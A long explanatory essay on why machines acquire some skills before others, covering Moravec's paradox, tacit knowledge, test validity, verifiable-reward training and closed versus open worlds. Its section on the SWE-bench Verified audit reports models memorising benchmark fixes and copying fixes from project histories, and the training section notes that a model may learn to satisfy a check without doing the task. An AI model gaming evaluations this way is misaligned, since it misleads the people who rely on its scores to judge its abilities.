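Nobody can measure past selection on a skill directly, so Erdil suggests estimating it from how much people differ in that skill. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* later adopted this measure. Erdil wouldn't expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but they could easily make one person ten times as productive in mathematical research. A large gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, therefore suggests that selection was weak and that machines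 will take over the task sooner. Erdil thinks this also explains why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse.

The gap between the median and the best human performance is misleading when a task has a ceiling. Almost every sighted adult can tell whether a light is on, so the gap is tiny, but a cheap sensor can do it too. Erdil offers the gap as one signal among several and says it doesn't always work.

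He thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, so he would expect tasks that are harder for people to be harder for machines too if natural selection had not favoured some skills so heavily. The positive correlations within single kinds of task, such as software work, are consistent with this.

### Innate structure

Five years earlier, Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, had drawn a different lesson from the small size of the genome. By his figures, specifying every connection in a human brain would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, while the genome holds at most about one gigabyte. Like Erdil, he concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain, but he thinks these rules can produce a great deal of behaviour with little or no learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts walk within hours. Closely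 related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Zador uses two imaginary species to explain why selection would favour innate ability. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, more young of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

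Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the brain's wiring rules over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts one brain during its lifetime. An artificial network that starts from random connections has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both loops, which helps explain why it needs so many examples. Zador and Erdil disagree less about humans than about other animals, because Zador calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other species.

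Zador later helped to test how much ability a small genome could carry. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network of about 636,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained smaller networks, with about 2,000 parameters in total, to generate the large network's connection strengths. These small networks stood in for the genome. Before any further training, the large network they generated recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller than the network, the generated network still recognised 79%. On a video game, performance remained nearly perfect when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

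These networks started at a higher level but learned no faster than others. A genome derived from digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, though one derived from colour photographs sped up learning on house numbers.

A genome too small to list a brain's connections could therefore still pass on some specific abilities, such as a monkey's fear of snakes. This weakens any version of Erdil's argument in which evolution can transmit almost no content. But the experiments are still far from biology. The group estimates that the human cortex would need at least 100,000-fold compression. The experiments also let what each network learned alter the genome directly, which the group acknowledges is biologically unrealistic. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found that heavily compressed solutions performed as well as directly trained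 networks, but only on two small tasks.

### Communication and reasoning

Erdil himself raised a counterexample to Moravec's explanation. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people can. He answers that selection for it was weak, because communicating well is of little use when the rest of the species is bad at it. This is plausible for anything like conversation but less so for signals in general, since a bird that sings badly may not find a mate.

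Bandwidth is also a poor basis for comparison, because two computers exchange data in a format their designers agreed on in advance, whereas people often have to work out what someone means from half a sentence and a glance. The larger problem for Erdil's theory is that nobody has an independent measure of past selection. Someone who learns that machines are good at a skill can therefore too easily decide that selection on it must have been weak.

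Moravec wrote that reasoning is effective only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, Narayanan objects, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that support, and the recent origin of reasoning wouldn't make it easy. Moravec's 1991 forecasts partly allowed for this. He expected reasoning programs to become superhuman when people gave them small amounts of clean information. But he thought that to gain most human abilities, they would have to be combined with a robot that could simulate its surroundings in detail, which he expected between 2030 and 2040.

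Zador also expected the older abilities to come first. In 2019 he thought the gap between AI and a mouse might be much larger than the gap between a mouse and a person, and that language and reason might be relatively easy once a machine had the right foundation. Language models soon reversed this order. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that AI systems can now pass medical licensing exams and write publishable prose, while robots still struggle with everyday physical tasks.

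This is good evidence that a machine can do much of what people call reasoning without first learning to move like an animal. It doesn't show that the older skills are irrelevant, because the models learned from text written by people who have them. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further, arguing that intelligence in general doesn't require physical intuition. It adds that a machine could in theory acquire such intuition without a body, although having one would make this much easier. Erdil's list of what is hard for machines has grown beyond seeing and moving to include agency and common sense, which Epoch AI's notes for a podcast with him describe as still difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning.

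### Object recognition as a test case

Object recognition is the best available test of the evolutionary argument. Vision is very old and must have been under strong selection, so the argument implies that it should be among the last abilities machines acquire. Yet performance rose dramatically around 2012 and 2013 with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to Narayanan, researchers had largely established the ideas by the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but needed graphics processors, which they had only just begun to use for AI when the breakthrough came. Moravec had not expected neural networks to solve the problem. In 1991 he listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

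The breakthrough in object recognition supports Moravec's older claim that vision mainly needed more computing power. He had also predicted in 1991 that hardware would match even the best-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years. But the breakthrough is harder to reconcile with the evolutionary argument. Erdil says it isn't surprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots, because language is a recent skill. By the same reasoning, chatbots should also have come before good object recognition, but good object recognition came about ten years before ChatGPT.

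A defender of the evolutionary explanation could reply that naming the object in a photograph is a small part of seeing, and that animals had to act on what they saw to survive. This reply has some support, since leading models in July 2026 still failed visual puzzles that people found easy. But the theory would be impossible to refute if its defenders excluded each part of vision as soon as machines mastered it.

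### Age or data

Another explanation is that machines do well where there is plenty of data to learn from. People have left huge records of recent skills such as writing, mathematics and programming, partly because they do them on paper or on a screen. They have recorded far less of what their hands do when they pick something up. Age and data therefore usually predict the same thing, and separating them requires old skills with a lot of data and new skills with little:

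| | Much recorded data | Little recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Old skill | Recognising objects in photographs | Handling unfamiliar objects |
| New skill | Programming | Managing a large organisation |

Machines should do best at programming and management if a skill's evolutionary age decides how well they do at it, and at programming and object recognition if the amount of training data does. The second prediction is closer to what has happened. Four hand-picked examples can't settle the question, but they show which comparisons would help.

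Erdil has an answer, because his theory also includes data. He expects machines to take over a task earlier if selection on it was weak and if they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, since more data can make up for worse algorithms. He considers management a very new skill that people are bad at, but he expects a severe shortage of data for it. On this account, a skill's evolutionary age affects how much data a machine needs to equal a person.

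The theory could be tested by comparing how much more data machines need than people do, for evolutionarily old skills and for new ones. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about images that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to hear as many answers. But language models also train on far more text than anyone could read, and language is new in evolutionary terms. Neither Zador nor Erdil shows that the difference is greater for old skills, as the theory requires.

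Narayanan suggests limits on AI that are unrelated to biology. A chess program gets immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, but there is no comparable feedback on millions of legal arguments. Medical reasoning may be limited by how much people know about medicine.

### Erdil's forecasts and events up to late 2026

Erdil used his theory to predict that AI would take over four kinds of work earlier, in part or in full: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research; software engineering; art that needs neither motor skill nor a human artist, such as novels, music and digital images; and much of the senior management work that people can do remotely. He expected AI to make managers more productive, but thought they would keep their jobs for social and legal reasons. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons because their work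 requires dexterity. He excluded teachers and pharmacists from this group, even though they work in person, because their jobs need no complex perception or motor skills.

The broad order still held in late 2026. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, from April of that year, describes rapid progress in mathematics, language and scientific prediction, and says AI can now write software. It also says that the most capable robot in a typical household is still a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Plumbing and car repair, which the paper doesn't discuss, also involve unfamiliar rooms and awkward objects.

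Employment figures also give some support. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But the decline could have other causes, and a drop in hiring doesn't show that AI has taken over the work.

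Driverless cars are an awkward case for the evolutionary explanation because driving relies heavily on perception and quick reactions. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that driverless cars and trucks were already on the roads, and he considered the cars much safer than human drivers. He also warns against expecting robotics to remain hard just because it has been hard so far, since people once expected the same of computer vision.

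Even the successful forecasts are weak evidence for the theory. When Erdil published them in December 2024, chatbots were already writing code and other programs were producing digital art. He gave an order without dates, and someone who knew nothing about evolution could have reached nearly the same order by comparing how much data from each kind of work was available online. Moravec's own timetable shows that the evolutionary argument does little to determine when machines will acquire a skill. In 1991 he predicted that robots of roughly 2000 to 2010 would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, because he expected computing power to increase a thousandfold within a decade.

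### An index based on the theory

In October 2025 Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics turned Erdil's theory into scores for about 19,000 tasks in the O*NET catalogue of American work. For *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, he asked three AI models to give each task 0, 1 or 2 on four variables, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

- Performance variance (PV): how much equally trained workers differ. A large difference scores 2.
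- Data abundance (DA): how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Tacit knowledge (TK): how much education and experience the task needs. The scale runs backwards, so a task that needs little scores 2.
- Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG): how far the human brain is better suited to the task. A purely digital task with no such advantage scores 2.

The score of an occupation is the weighted average of its tasks:

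E = Σ w × (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 ÷ Σ w

The weight w is 2 for tasks essential to the occupation and 1 for the rest. A task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2 would contribute 1.5.

Management, science and technical occupations scored highest for exposure, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, while riggers and power-line installers were near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The index correlated at 0.72 with an earlier one that estimated where language models could save workers time, but it correlated negatively with several indices that predate such models.

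Schaal notes that these results closely match Erdil's forecasts, but the match was largely built into the instructions given to the models. These stated that high variance suggests evolution has not optimised a task, and that physical manipulation gives the human brain an advantage. They gave plumbing repair as an example of a score of 0 and debugging software as an example of a score of 2. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the scores, although he doubts that they explain most of the agreement. The correlation of 0.72 does not show that the scores are right either, since the earlier index also used an AI model's judgements of the same catalogue.

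Scores on the tacit-knowledge variable correlated negatively with those on the other three, so averaging all four partly cancels them out. The instructions also define tacit knowledge as something that senior staff have and new recruits lack. By that definition, picking up a cup requires almost none and should be easy to automate. But it is a clear case of a tacit skill, because people can do it without being able to fully explain how, and it is the kind of task Moravec said would be hardest for machines.

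The models also did not fully agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores for only about 60% of the tasks and rated almost anyone with "technician" in their job title as highly exposed, which may be why pharmacy technicians ranked among the top five occupations. Schaal did not test whether AI systems could do the tasks, but he published the scores so that other researchers can compare them with what happens.

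## Intelligence that can be written down and tested

Checkers and intelligence tests, Moravec's examples of what computers did well, both have results that other people can check. Anyone who knows the rules of checkers can see who won, and anyone with the answer key can mark the test. Legible intelligence is competence at tasks like these, where someone can state in advance what counts as success and an outsider, either a person or a program, can check the result without taking the word of whoever did the task. Whether a task meets these conditions has nothing to do with when the skill it requires evolved.

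Legible tasks needn't involve abstract reasoning. A spirit level shows whether a bricklayer's wall is level. Choosing a scientific problem to spend ten years on takes a lot of abstract thought, but no one can say beforehand what the right choice would look like. Legible tasks needn't be easy either, since a proof can take centuries to find even if other mathematicians can check it in a week. Some are useless, such as reciting ten thousand digits of π, which anyone with a printout can check. Bringing up a child well matters enormously, but there are no set criteria for grading it.

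### Five tasks

Most everyday tasks are legible to some degree:

| Task | Can someone state success in advance? | Can an outsider check it? | Can people explain how they do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a chess problem | Yes: checkmate within a set number of moves | Yes, by trying every reply | Partly |
| Diagnosing an illness | Yes in an exam, less so in a clinic | Sometimes, after tests or a long wait | Partly |
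| Telling a joke | Roughly: the audience laughs | Yes, for one audience | Hardly |
| Parallel parking | Yes: in the space, near the kerb, no bumps | Yes, with a tape measure | Hardly |
| Calming a crying child | Only vaguely | Only whether the crying stopped | Hardly |

Diagnosis is easier to test in an exam than in a clinic because the examiners have already settled the answer. A real patient may have two illnesses at once, or recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. A tester can count the laughs a joke gets, but a joke that works at a wedding may get none in the office, and people also laugh to be polite. Calming a child is the hardest of the five to write down and test. It is easy to check whether the child has gone quiet, but a threat or a bag of sweets would also produce silence. The right goal depends on why the child is crying, and some of the effects, such as whether the child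 comes to the parent next time, appear much later.

A task is legible if people can specify the result, whether or not they can describe the method. Parallel parking, for example, is highly legible even though most drivers can't explain how they judge when to turn the wheel.

### Knowing more than one can tell

A tacit skill is one that people can use but cannot fully put into words or rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. The economist Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). In conventional programming, a programmer has to know every step of a task to tell the computer what to do. People don't know the steps behind much of what they do, such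 as breaking an egg over a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph or developing a hypothesis. Autor called this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox.

Developing a hypothesis is hard for people and breaking an egg is easy, but programmers can't write down the rules for either. The work they can write rules for, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, is mostly in the middle of the pay scale. Autor found that the share of American workers in sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while employment grew among both professionals and service workers such as cleaners. If machines first took over the work people find hardest, as Moravec's paradox implies, professionals' share of jobs should have fallen before clerks' did. Autor notes that trade, offshoring and other factors also changed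 the job market, so these figures don't establish how much of the decline was due to computers.

He preferred to call the problem Polanyi's paradox rather than Moravec's because Polanyi's also explains why reasoning was easy to program. People invented arithmetic and formal logic to deal with formal problems, so programmers already had the rules. Common sense and movement evolved without written rules, so programmers have to work the rules out from behaviour. This explains the early success with algebra and checkers without assuming that evolution has optimised anything.

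But a program doesn't have to use the human method. An engineer can calculate the steering for a parallel park from the dimensions of the car and the space, without asking a driver. Chess programs search through millions of positions that no grandmaster considers. Tacit knowledge therefore prevents conventional programming only if nobody can find another method.

### Learning from examples

A machine can also learn a tacit skill from examples. Autor uses the example of recognising a chair. A programmer might require legs, arms, a seat and a back, but this rule excludes stools, and making the back and arms optional lets in tables. A machine learning system instead looks for statistical patterns that distinguish the chairs in a large set of pictures that people have labelled.

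To learn from the labels, the system needs a score. In a common method, it assigns a probability p to the correct label for each picture and receives a penalty of −ln p. If a picture shows a chair and the system gives "chair" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gives "chair" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average penalty. The people who labelled the pictures had to recognise a chair but did not have to define one. Language models can learn without such labels, because the next word in a piece of text serves as the correct answer.

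*The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) argues that AI has removed the old limit that confined computers to tasks with explicit rules. Autor now finds it harder to say what AI cannot do than what it can. The knowledge generally remains tacit. He writes that "computers now know more than they can tell us", because a network trained to recognize chairs contains no definition of a chair that a person could read.

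Learning from examples removes the need to explain a method, but someone still has to supply the examples and a way to score them. This helps explain what happened to the tasks Autor listed in 2014. There are vast numbers of persuasive paragraphs, and language models now write prose good enough to publish. There are far fewer records of the forces in a cook's fingers as an egg breaks. Videos of parents calming children exist, but viewers usually couldn't tell whether the parent had handled it well.

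### What an intelligence test shows about a person

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A score on a few tasks therefore helps predict performance on many that the test leaves out. For example, an employer may learn something useful from how well an applicant continues number sequences, even if the job never requires it.

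The size of the effect depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. Suppose that k tests all correlate at r with one another and also with some outside task, such as learning a new job. The correlation between the total score and the outside task is then:

R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.4, one test correlates with the outside task at 0.4, and the total of ten tests at about 0.59. Each additional test helps less, and the correlation never exceeds √0.4, or about 0.63. If r is 0, the total does not predict the task, however many tests it includes. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but the formula shows that prediction depends on how the tests correlate with the outside task as well as with each other.

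A test score is valid if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A test can be valid for one group and not for another, because the correlations between its scores and other abilities depend on who takes it. Human test-takers have similar brains and have usually had some schooling. Someone who can solve equations can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room, because people learn to count first.

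### Why the same score means less for a machine

A pocket calculator would beat everyone on the arithmetic part of an intelligence test, but no one could infer its vocabulary from that score. Language models have a much wider range of abilities, but doing well on one test may still not mean they have the other abilities we would expect in a person. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that when two abilities go together in people, a machine may have one without the other. This would explain why an AI agent can hold a fluent philosophical discussion and still make elementary mistakes. In the recent visual puzzles described earlier, for example, leading models that can do difficult professional work failed to count the loops in a tangle.

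An older example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* lists it among reasoning systems that excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings. A person who won that quiz would probably also be good at looking up information and summarising it for a colleague.

Scores may well correlate across language models too, since larger models trained on more text tend to be better at many tasks. That correlation would help predict which of two models will do better on a similar new task, but it wouldn't mean that a model with a lawyer's exam score can do everything else a lawyer can.

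A machine may also have trained on questions very like those in the test. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence should therefore be distinguished from skill. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes his definition, which measures intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two systems both solve 90% of a certain kind of puzzle, one after practising on 20 and the other after two million, they are equally skilled. But if they started with the same knowledge, the one that needed only 20 is more intelligent by this definition.

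The comparison is harder between a person and a language model. A model's experience includes much of the internet, and few people outside the company that built it know exactly which parts. People start with abilities that evolved, which are also hard to quantify. One solution is to test both on something new, such as the unfamiliar interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. For many practical purposes, though, only skill matters, as when someone wants a bug fixed and doesn't care how much training the model needed to fix it.

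### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report or request and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken other parts of the code. The task seems ideally legible because a program can check the result in minutes.

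OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.
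- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models had trouble with. But even if the other 362 were sound, the 82 faulty problems would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge would then have difficulty scoring above about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

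Some models had information that wasn't in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark and found that all three had seen at least some of the problems in training. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

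A model's total score is difficult to interpret because bad tests lower it and memorised answers raise it. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, but did not estimate how many points this accounted for. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less memorisation. It later withdrew that recommendation, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

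The audits show that success can be hard to specify even when a program checks the work automatically, but they don't show that models are bad at programming. OpenAI had tried to remove such specification faults in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

### Training on a verifiable reward

Developers can use automatic checks for training as well as testing. A verifiable reward is one that such a check computes, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running software tests. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article from an investment firm, credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. A common version works like this:

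1. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer.
2. The model writes several answers, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
3. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
5. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, then moves on to another problem.

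Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Some versions also divide these numbers by their standard deviation, here about 0.43, which doesn't change their signs.

A toy model with a single adjustable number, θ, shows the effect. Let p be the probability of a right answer, and let θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that raising θ makes right answers more likely. The model starts with p = 0.25, which makes θ about −1.10. Raising θ slightly increases the logarithm of the probability of a right answer by 0.75 times as much, and reduces that of a wrong answer by 0.25 times as much. The algorithm multiplies these effects by the results from step 4 and averages them over the eight answers:

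(2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 × 0.25) / 8 ≈ 0.19

Adding this amount to θ raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to about 29%. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the algorithm changes each only slightly, over many problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so the method suits skills that people can't fully explain but whose results can be checked. But the model has to succeed sometimes, because if all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With a 1% chance of success per answer, this happens about 92% of the time. The checker also rewards correct answers reached by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task.

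### Whether machines learn checkable tasks first

Wei claims in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easily someone can check a solution. He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, because anyone who can check solutions can also build an environment for reinforcement learning. A tacit skill could therefore be a poor candidate for conventional programming, because people can't describe the method (Polanyi's paradox), but a good one for training if they can check the result.

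Results in mathematics and programming fit the claim. Wing VC reports that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, although memorised answers may account for some of the increase. The olympiad is also an imperfect example, because contestants write proofs and people mark them.

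Other results show that models can fail at tasks whose answers are easy to check. The models that Belotti and colleagues tested usually miscounted the zeros in a grid, though the count is easy to check. Answers about the loops in a tangle are just as easy to check. Wei could reply that developers haven't trained models on such puzzles because there is little money in them, and that models will soon solve them once somebody does. That may be true, since the best model already counted the zeros correctly in most attempts. But Wei's claim would then be about what developers could train a model to do, and it would be less useful for predicting the order in which machines will learn things.

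Models can also do well at tasks that are hard to check. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers accepted written work by models, and no program could have marked most of it. The models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, and developers commonly train them further on people's ratings of their answers.

The success in mathematics and programming may also be partly due to data. Both fields have large public collections of worked solutions, so a model trained on them starts with a reasonable chance of producing correct answers for the checker to reward. Separating the two explanations would require comparing tasks that have similar amounts of data but differ in how easily answers can be checked. Even then, progress is easier to see on tasks with automatic scores, because researchers can measure it every time a new model comes out.

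Wei points out that preparation can also make a task easier to check, as when someone writes test cases for a programming problem in advance. Similarly, hospitals could record what turned out to be wrong with each patient, and developers could score diagnoses against those records. Calming a child would still be hard to score, but experienced parents could rate different responses, and a model could train on their ratings.

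## Closed and open worlds

Running a shop is fairly legible, because anyone with the accounts can check whether the shop made a profit. But nobody can list in advance everything that might happen to it, from a burst pipe to a new kind of competitor. The shop operates in an open world, a setting where situations can arise that the designer of a system could not have listed. Chess is a closed world, because its possible situations, its rules and what counts as winning are fixed and known to the designer. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have each made a similar distinction, but with different boundaries.

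### Where the distinction comes from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, where too few similar decisions exist to show how likely he is to be wrong.

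The manufacturer may know every outcome that matters to him, since the extension will either pay or not, and lack only the odds. Today "Knightian uncertainty" often has a narrower meaning, which is the one used here. It refers to uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to because the possible outcomes are not all known. Knight mentions unknown outcomes only briefly, as occurrences so unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. He also thought that risk and uncertainty differ in degree, because no two cases are completely alike and none is completely unique.

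The statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published 1954) was concerned with listing the possibilities. Suppose a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three acts give six consequences to compare. If the cook also doesn't know whether one bad egg would spoil the omelette, there are four states. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so 20 questions produce about a million.

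Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complex. People must therefore confine their attention to a "small world" in which they can plan for every possibility in advance, but he could give no general rule for choosing one. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one in which some problems cannot be worked out until they arise.

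By this standard, chess is a closed world, though not a small one, because its rules determine every possible position but no one can examine them all. Faster computers and good shortcuts help when the list of possible states is too long, but they help much less when the list is incomplete, because Savage's method of adding another state works only if someone thinks to ask about what is missing.

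In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured problems and ill-structured ones, such as designing a house, was vague, and that AI needed no new kind of technique to cross it. He argued that any problem looks ill structured to a machine that works one step at a time and draws relevant information from a very large memory or the outside world. This is an early argument against treating openness as a barrier, though it assumes that the machine can find the information it needs in one of those two places.

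The computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced the term "closed-world assumption" in 1978 for the rule of treating a statement as false if it doesn't follow from what a database contains. If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, there isn't one. The rule would be dangerous for medical records, where a missing allergy may just mean that nobody asked. The term has another meaning in machine learning, where *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the assumption that a system will meet only the categories it met in training. For example, a program trained on lung scans from before 2020 had no category for COVID-19.

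The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided the environments in which people learn from experience into kind and wicked. In a kind environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and the cases people learn from resemble the ones they will face later. In a wicked environment, feedback is late, missing or misleading. One of his examples of a wicked environment involves a doctor who became known for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The doctor's predictions came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

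A task can be closed by one of these definitions and open by another. A trainee who sorts X-rays into ten known diagnoses but never learns which answers were right works in a closed world and a wicked environment. A weather forecaster works in an open world, since the atmosphere may do something nobody has recorded before, but the environment is fairly kind because the forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

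### Six properties

It is therefore more useful to ask about several properties separately:

- Fixed rules: the possible actions, their effects and the definition of success stay the same.
- Complete information: whoever is acting can see everything that matters.
- Stable distribution: the same kinds of situation keep coming up, about equally often. If they don't, the result is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.
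- Prompt feedback: the results of an action are soon clear.
- A chance to start again: a mistake does no lasting damage.
- No adapting agents: nobody else changes their behaviour in response.

The table rates six activities on these properties. "Closed" means the activity has the property, "open" means it lacks it, and "mixed" means it partly has it.

| | Chess | Poker | Factory cell | City driving | Legal advice | Running a shop |
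|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Closed | Closed | Closed | Mixed | Mixed | Open |
| Complete information | Closed | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Stable distribution | Mixed | Mixed | Closed | Mixed | Mixed | Open |
| Prompt feedback | Closed | Mixed | Closed | Mixed | Open | Mixed |
| Chance to start again | Closed | Closed | Mixed | Open | Open | Mixed |
| No adapting agents | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Open | Open |

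These are rough judgements about typical cases. The factory cell is a fenced-off robot that handles one kind of part, always delivered in the same position. It can replace a dropped part but not always a damaged machine. A driver knows at once about a collision but may never notice a near miss. Lawyers may wait years to learn whether a court will uphold a contract they drafted, and in the meantime a judge may interpret the law differently. Shopkeepers see their sales every day but notice a loss of customers' trust much more slowly.

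Adding up the scores would be misleading because the properties affect each other. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, but they know the whole deck. In two-player Texas Hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that the opponent holds one of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible two-card hands. The opponent may bluff in a new way but can't add a card to the deck. Fixed rules limit a chess opponent in the same way. People have more freedom in law and retail, where an opposing lawyer can make an argument no court has heard and a competitor can start selling something that didn't exist last year.

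*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) counts both chess and poker among the games that AI has mastered. So hidden information and clever opponents don't prevent machines from mastering a task as long as the rules are fixed. A closed world can also have late feedback and irreversible mistakes, which make learning slow or difficult but add no situations to the designer's list. Whether a world is open in the strict sense depends mainly on whether the rules and the distribution can change, and on whether other agents are free to change them.

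### How a Markov decision process closes the world

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The transition function gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function gives the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

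A robot that moves a part from a tray to a fixture could have four states: the part is in the tray, in the gripper, in the fixture or on the floor. Its transitions and rewards might be:

| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| In the tray | Grasp | In the gripper (95%); still in the tray (5%) |
| In the gripper | Place | In the fixture, reward 1 (98%); on the floor, reward −1 (2%) |

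A failed grasp carries no penalty, so the robot keeps trying until it has the part. Its average reward per part is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.96. But a worker might leave a glove in the tray. None of the four states includes a glove, and the table has no probability for what happens if the robot grasps it. The designer could add a state called "anything else" and have the robot stop in that state. This works if stopping is safe and the robot can tell that something is wrong.

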